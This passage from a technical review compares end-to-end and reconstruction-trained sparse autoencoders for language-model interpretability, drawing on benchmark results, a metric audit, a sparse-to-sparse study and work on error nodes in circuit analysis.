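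An accurate description of when a feature fires also may not predict what happens when someone changes it. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* compares how removing the same feature changes the logits in many contexts. Few features had one consistent effect. Features that helped the model copy words from the prompt mostly had scattered effects, as one would expect, since the word to copy varies with the prompt. Such a feature can be interpretable and important to the model but still be a poor tool for steering it in a fixed direction.

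### Karvonen's results on SAEBench

SAEBench, which Karvonen and others published in 2025, tests SAEs on practical tasks. Five of them matter here:

- Sparse probing measures how accurately one feature, or a few, can identify a concept such as a text's topic.
- RAVEL measures whether changing features can alter one fact about something, such as a city's country, and leave related facts, such as its language, unchanged.
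- The feature absorption test looks for general features that stay off because a more specific feature has taken over part of their job, as when a feature for words starting with S fails to fire on "short".
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned a false association, for example between profession and gender, and measures how much of this bias disappears when researchers switch off the features linked to gender.
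- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) measures whether switching off the features linked to one concept harms a classifier for that concept more than classifiers for related ones.

Karvonen compared three ways of training an SAE: squared error alone, squared error followed by a short fine-tune on the combined loss, and the combined loss throughout. The SAEs trained on the combined loss throughout scored notably lower on RAVEL, feature absorption, SCR and TPP, despite similar cross-entropy. Neither of Braun and colleagues' methods uses this loss, so the result may not apply to them.

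In a separate experiment, Karvonen fine-tuned finished SAEs for Gemma-2-2B on 15 million tokens. ReLU SAEs improved substantially on sparse probing and RAVEL but got worse on SCR and TPP. TopK SAEs changed less, and their changes were less consistent. They tended to improve on SCR and TPP and get worse on RAVEL and on unlearning, which tests how well knowledge can be removed from a model.

Karvonen suggests two reasons for the difference. ReLU SAEs start with worse reconstructions, which may lower their scores on these tasks. Shrinkage may also have led them to learn less faithful features, leaving more for training on the model's predictions to correct.

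### Why might the scores fall?

One of Karvonen's explanations for the lower scores is that training on the KL divergence uses unshuffled activations. This may explain some of the decline after fine-tuning, because the SAEBench SAEs were originally trained on shuffled activations. It is a weaker explanation for the SAEs trained on the combined loss throughout, because the SAEs trained on squared error in that comparison also used unshuffled activations, from the same texts in the same order. The lack of shuffling could account for that gap only if it harms training on the KL divergence more than training on squared error.

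Karvonen tested the explanation by fine-tuning TopK SAEs with batches of 2 and 32 texts. Larger batches mix more texts and should therefore reduce the problem, but the SAEBench scores differed only slightly. This is evidence against the explanation for fine-tuned TopK SAEs, but it isn't conclusive. Each run used 25 million tokens, so the run with larger batches had only a sixteenth as many training steps. The test also did not cover SAEs trained on the combined loss from the start.

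Karvonen also suggests that end-to-end features may be more faithful to the model's computation but harder for people to interpret. The model's variables may be more entangled than the neat concepts that SAEBench tests for. An SAE that captured those variables accurately could then score badly on tests for a single "French" or "nurse" feature.

This could explain low scores on several tasks, but the same argument could defend almost any SAE that did badly, so it needs independent evidence that the SAE is faithful to the model. RAVEL partly tests this by measuring how the model's answers change when the SAE's features are changed. If an SAE finds the directions the model uses for a city's country, changing them should change the country the model gives. A low score could still mean that the model itself stores the country and language together.

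### Which comparisons survive the audit?

Chanin audited six SAEBench tests, including automated interpretability and a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. The audit did not cover feature absorption or unlearning.

To measure noise, Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. This gave the smallest gap in scores between two SAEs that would be meaningful at 95% confidence if a researcher tested each one once. Chanin also trained SAEs on artificial data with known features to check whether better SAEs scored higher, and tracked scores during training on Gemma-2-2B.

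TPP did badly on all of these checks. Karvonen's main results come from switching off 20 features, and at that setting the SAE in Chanin's noise test scored 0.045 on average. By Chanin's formula, the scores of two SAEs would have to differ by about 0.063 to be distinguished from noise, which is more than the average score itself. With 10 features switched off, TPP scores on the artificial data had almost no correlation with how well SAEs matched the true directions. With 500 switched off, the scores of SAEs for Gemma-2-2B fell during training.

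SCR is less noisy but can rank worse SAEs above better ones. With 10 features switched off, its correlation with quality on the artificial data was 0.65, but it ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones. With 50 features switched off, the correlation was −0.31, so better SAEs tended to score lower. Karvonen's setting lies between these two. Chanin recommends using neither SCR nor TPP.

RAVEL was much more reliable. A gap of 0.004 in its main score exceeds the noise between test runs. When Chanin shuffled the SAE's directions, this score fell from 0.697 to 0.290, so it depends on what the features do. Sparse probing also tracked quality on the artificial data, but shuffling the directions barely changed its score, so it tests only the encoder.

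The table combines these findings with Karvonen's. A dash means that Karvonen singles out no change.

| Task | ReLU SAEs after fine-tuning | TopK SAEs after fine-tuning | Combined loss throughout | Result of the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | Better | Worse | Worse | Fairly reliable |
| Sparse probing | Better | – | – | Usable, but tests only the encoder |
| Feature absorption | – | – | Worse | Not audited |
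| SCR | Worse | Better | Worse | Avoid |
| TPP | Worse | Better | Worse | Avoid |

Without SCR and TPP, the results look less mixed for each kind of SAE. Fine-tuning a ReLU SAE brings two improvements and no clear decline. For TopK SAEs, excluding these metrics removes both improvements and leaves the decline on RAVEL. SAEs trained on the combined loss throughout still do worse on RAVEL and absorption, so the audit weakens but doesn't eliminate the case against them.

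Even these conclusions are tentative. Karvonen plots the scores without listing them, so the smaller changes are hard to compare with Chanin's thresholds. The thresholds also cover only the noise from repeating a test on one SAE. When Chanin trained four similar designs with three random seeds each, a different design scored best on single-feature sparse probing for each seed. RAVEL's main score was one of only seven measures, out of 34, on which the differences between designs clearly exceeded training noise.

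### The sparse-to-sparse study

A larger comparison supports end-to-end training on other tasks. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) studied eight language models, from GPT-2 small to Gemma-2-2B. It proposed sparse-to-sparse (S2S) learning and included an end-to-end SAE as a baseline.

S2S trains a set of sparse features at each layer to predict which features will be active at the next layer, and how strongly. An encoder keeps the 32 strongest features, and a decoder uses them to predict the next layer's activation. The next layer's encoder turns this prediction into features, and training compares these with the features of the real activation. The last layer instead learns to match the model's output distribution. Training runs from the last layer to the first, so information about the output reaches earlier layers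 indirectly.

To compare the methods, Kaneko and colleagues replaced the activation after one layer at a time and measured the KL divergence of the predictions. They then switched off the strongest 1, 2, 4 or 8 features and measured how much the KL divergence rose.

Finally, they steered the models towards positive or negative sentiment and towards true answers. For sentiment, they calculated how much more active each feature was in positive sentences than in negative ones, and added a multiple of these differences to the feature activations while the model generated text. Strong steering can make any method look effective, so they adjusted the multiple for each method until steering changed the output by the same amount, a KL divergence of 0.05 nats per token.

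The table gives results for GPT-2 Large, averaged over five random seeds. The sentiment column is the change in the probability that a classifier assigned to positive sentiment. The truthfulness column is the gain in accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

| Method | Output KL | Rise in KL after ablation | Sentiment | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 0.088 | 0.089 | 0.146 | 0.293 |
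| TopK SAE | 0.081 | 0.112 | 0.162 | 0.352 |
| End-to-end SAE | 0.049 | 0.191 | 0.174 | 0.432 |
| S2S | 0.046 | 0.229 | 0.197 | 0.498 |

On all four measures, the end-to-end SAE did better than both SAEs trained for reconstruction. The first two results hold across all eight models. Output KL averaged 0.052 for the end-to-end SAEs and 0.083 for the TopK SAEs, and the rise after ablation averaged 0.185 for the end-to-end SAEs and 0.107 for the TopK SAEs. S2S beat the end-to-end SAE in most comparisons, although the end-to-end SAE steered sentiment slightly better on Pythia-160M.

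End-to-end SAEs are trained to minimize output KL, so a low value is expected. The ablation result is more informative, but it still depends on the SAE's output. If that output has a much smaller norm than the original activation, as with Braun and colleagues' e2e SAEs, removing one feature changes a larger share of what later layers receive. Kaneko and colleagues did check that feature strength alone doesn't explain the effect. On GPT-2 Large, removing the end-to-end SAE's strongest features raised the KL divergence by 0.191, while removing active features matched for strength raised it by 0.139.

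Steering provides the most independent evidence that the features are useful, since none of the methods trains on sentiment or truthfulness. For the same overall change in the output, the end-to-end SAE produced more of the desired change. On GPT-2 Large, its lead over the TopK SAE was about 7% for sentiment and about 23% for truthfulness.

The truthfulness gains are surprisingly large for such small models. If 0.432 is an absolute change, the steered model answered about 43 more questions in every 100 correctly. Adding the same vector to every answer can't supply facts that GPT-2 Large never learned, so some of the gain may come from favouring the style of the benchmark's correct answers.

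Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge that two interventions with the same KL divergence can differ in how specific they are. One may change only the sentiment, while the other also changes the topic. They tested steering only on sentiment and truthfulness in English, and they did not ask people to judge the features. Their significance tests compare S2S with the other methods, not end-to-end SAEs with reconstruction-trained ones. They also reimplemented every baseline and do not make clear which of Braun and colleagues' two losses the end-to-end SAE used.

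S2S made two passes over the training data, while the baselines made one. Giving the end-to-end SAE a second pass barely changed how strongly its features corresponded between layers, but the study reports no steering results for that version. S2S also took much less time to train than the end-to-end SAE, at 12.3 hours versus 50 on Gemma-2-2B. A standard SAE took 8.2 hours. If other groups can reproduce these results, researchers who want features for steering may have little reason to choose end-to-end training over S2S.

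### Error nodes in circuit analysis

End-to-end training should help most with circuit analysis, in which researchers trace how particular features together produce a behaviour. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks and colleagues did this with SAE features for tasks such as making a verb agree with its subject. Because an SAE misses part of each activation, their method adds the reconstruction error back to the circuit as a separate "error node". If the error is computed on the original input and held fixed, the model gives exactly its original outputs, even with SAEs at many layers (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026)).

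Suppose researchers want to explain why the model prefers one word on one prompt and another word on a second prompt. Let $m$ be the difference between the two words' logits, and let a prime mark values from the second prompt. For small changes,

$$m - m' \approx \sum_i (c_i - c_i')\, d_i \cdot \nabla m + (e - e') \cdot \nabla m$$

Here $\nabla m$ is the gradient of $m$ with respect to the activation. Each term in the sum is one feature's contribution, and the last term is the error node's. Nobody can read the error node as a list of concepts, so whatever passes through it remains unexplained. Karvonen notes that the error node is often among the most important contributors to the result. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) includes the error in the circuit as a separate node whenever its estimated contribution is large enough.

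The earlier contrast between directions A and B also applies to error nodes. Suppose the two activations differ by 3 along A and by 1 along B, and the gradient is 0.1 along A and 2 along B. The total difference in $m$ is then 0.3 + 2 = 2.3. A local SAE that keeps A and drops B has a squared error of only 1, but its error node accounts for 2 of the 2.3, or 87%. End-to-end training favours an SAE that keeps B and drops A, which has a squared error of 9 but an error node that accounts for only 13% of the difference.

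Larger dictionaries may not eliminate SAE error. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that part of the error stays constant as SAEs grow, if the number of active features is fixed. It also notes that circuit analysis relies on large noise terms that complicate interpretation.

Error nodes can also hide a failure of the features. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) changed a fact stored in a language model and then analysed the model with transcoders trained before the change. On prompts about the changed fact, a score for how much of the computation passed through features fell by about 0.3, while a more lenient score for how complete the explanation was fell by only about 0.06. The paper attributes the gap to error nodes, which absorbed what the transcoders could no longer model.

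However, an SAE with a low KL divergence can still have a large error node. Suppose an e2e SAE reproduced the direction of every activation perfectly but shrank its length to 0.31 of the original, the average Braun and colleagues measured before layer 6. Because of layer normalisation, the predictions might hardly change. But the error would be 0.69 times the activation, so the error node would account for 69% of the difference between the prompts. For the e2e+downstream SAE, whose average was 0.56, the figure would be 44%. Rescaling the SAE's output before computing the error would remove this effect if shrinkage were the only problem.

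There appears to be no published circuit analysis that compares end-to-end SAEs with local ones. Karvonen expects the lower KL divergence from fine-tuning to help with circuit analysis but did not test this.

The closest evidence comes from Hu and colleagues, who studied how the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B differs from the model it was built on. They added sparse features alongside the older model's MLPs and trained these features to reproduce the reasoning model's activations and predictions. Part of the loss is a KL divergence computed after running one model's activations through the later layers of the other. They describe this as extending end-to-end SAE training to many layers.

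They then traced which features make the model write hesitation words such as "wait", and found about 5,600, or 2.5% of the total. Removing them cut response length by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Suppressing the same features in the original reasoning model also shortened its responses, with a slight loss of accuracy, so the features matter there and not only in the sparse copy. But training also matched activations at every layer, so the result does not show how much the KL terms contributed.

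A lower KL divergence may not give better circuits. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each MLP and trained a small correction to their output. This gave a lower KL divergence than transcoders, despite much worse reconstruction. But when they traced circuits with neurons, more of the computation fell outside the chosen units than with one of the two transcoder families they tested. The circuits apparently used the neurons without the trained correction, so this isn't a clean test. A cleaner one would trace the same behaviour with local, fine-tuned and e2e+downstream SAEs at the same L0, and compare how much of the effect passes through their error nodes.
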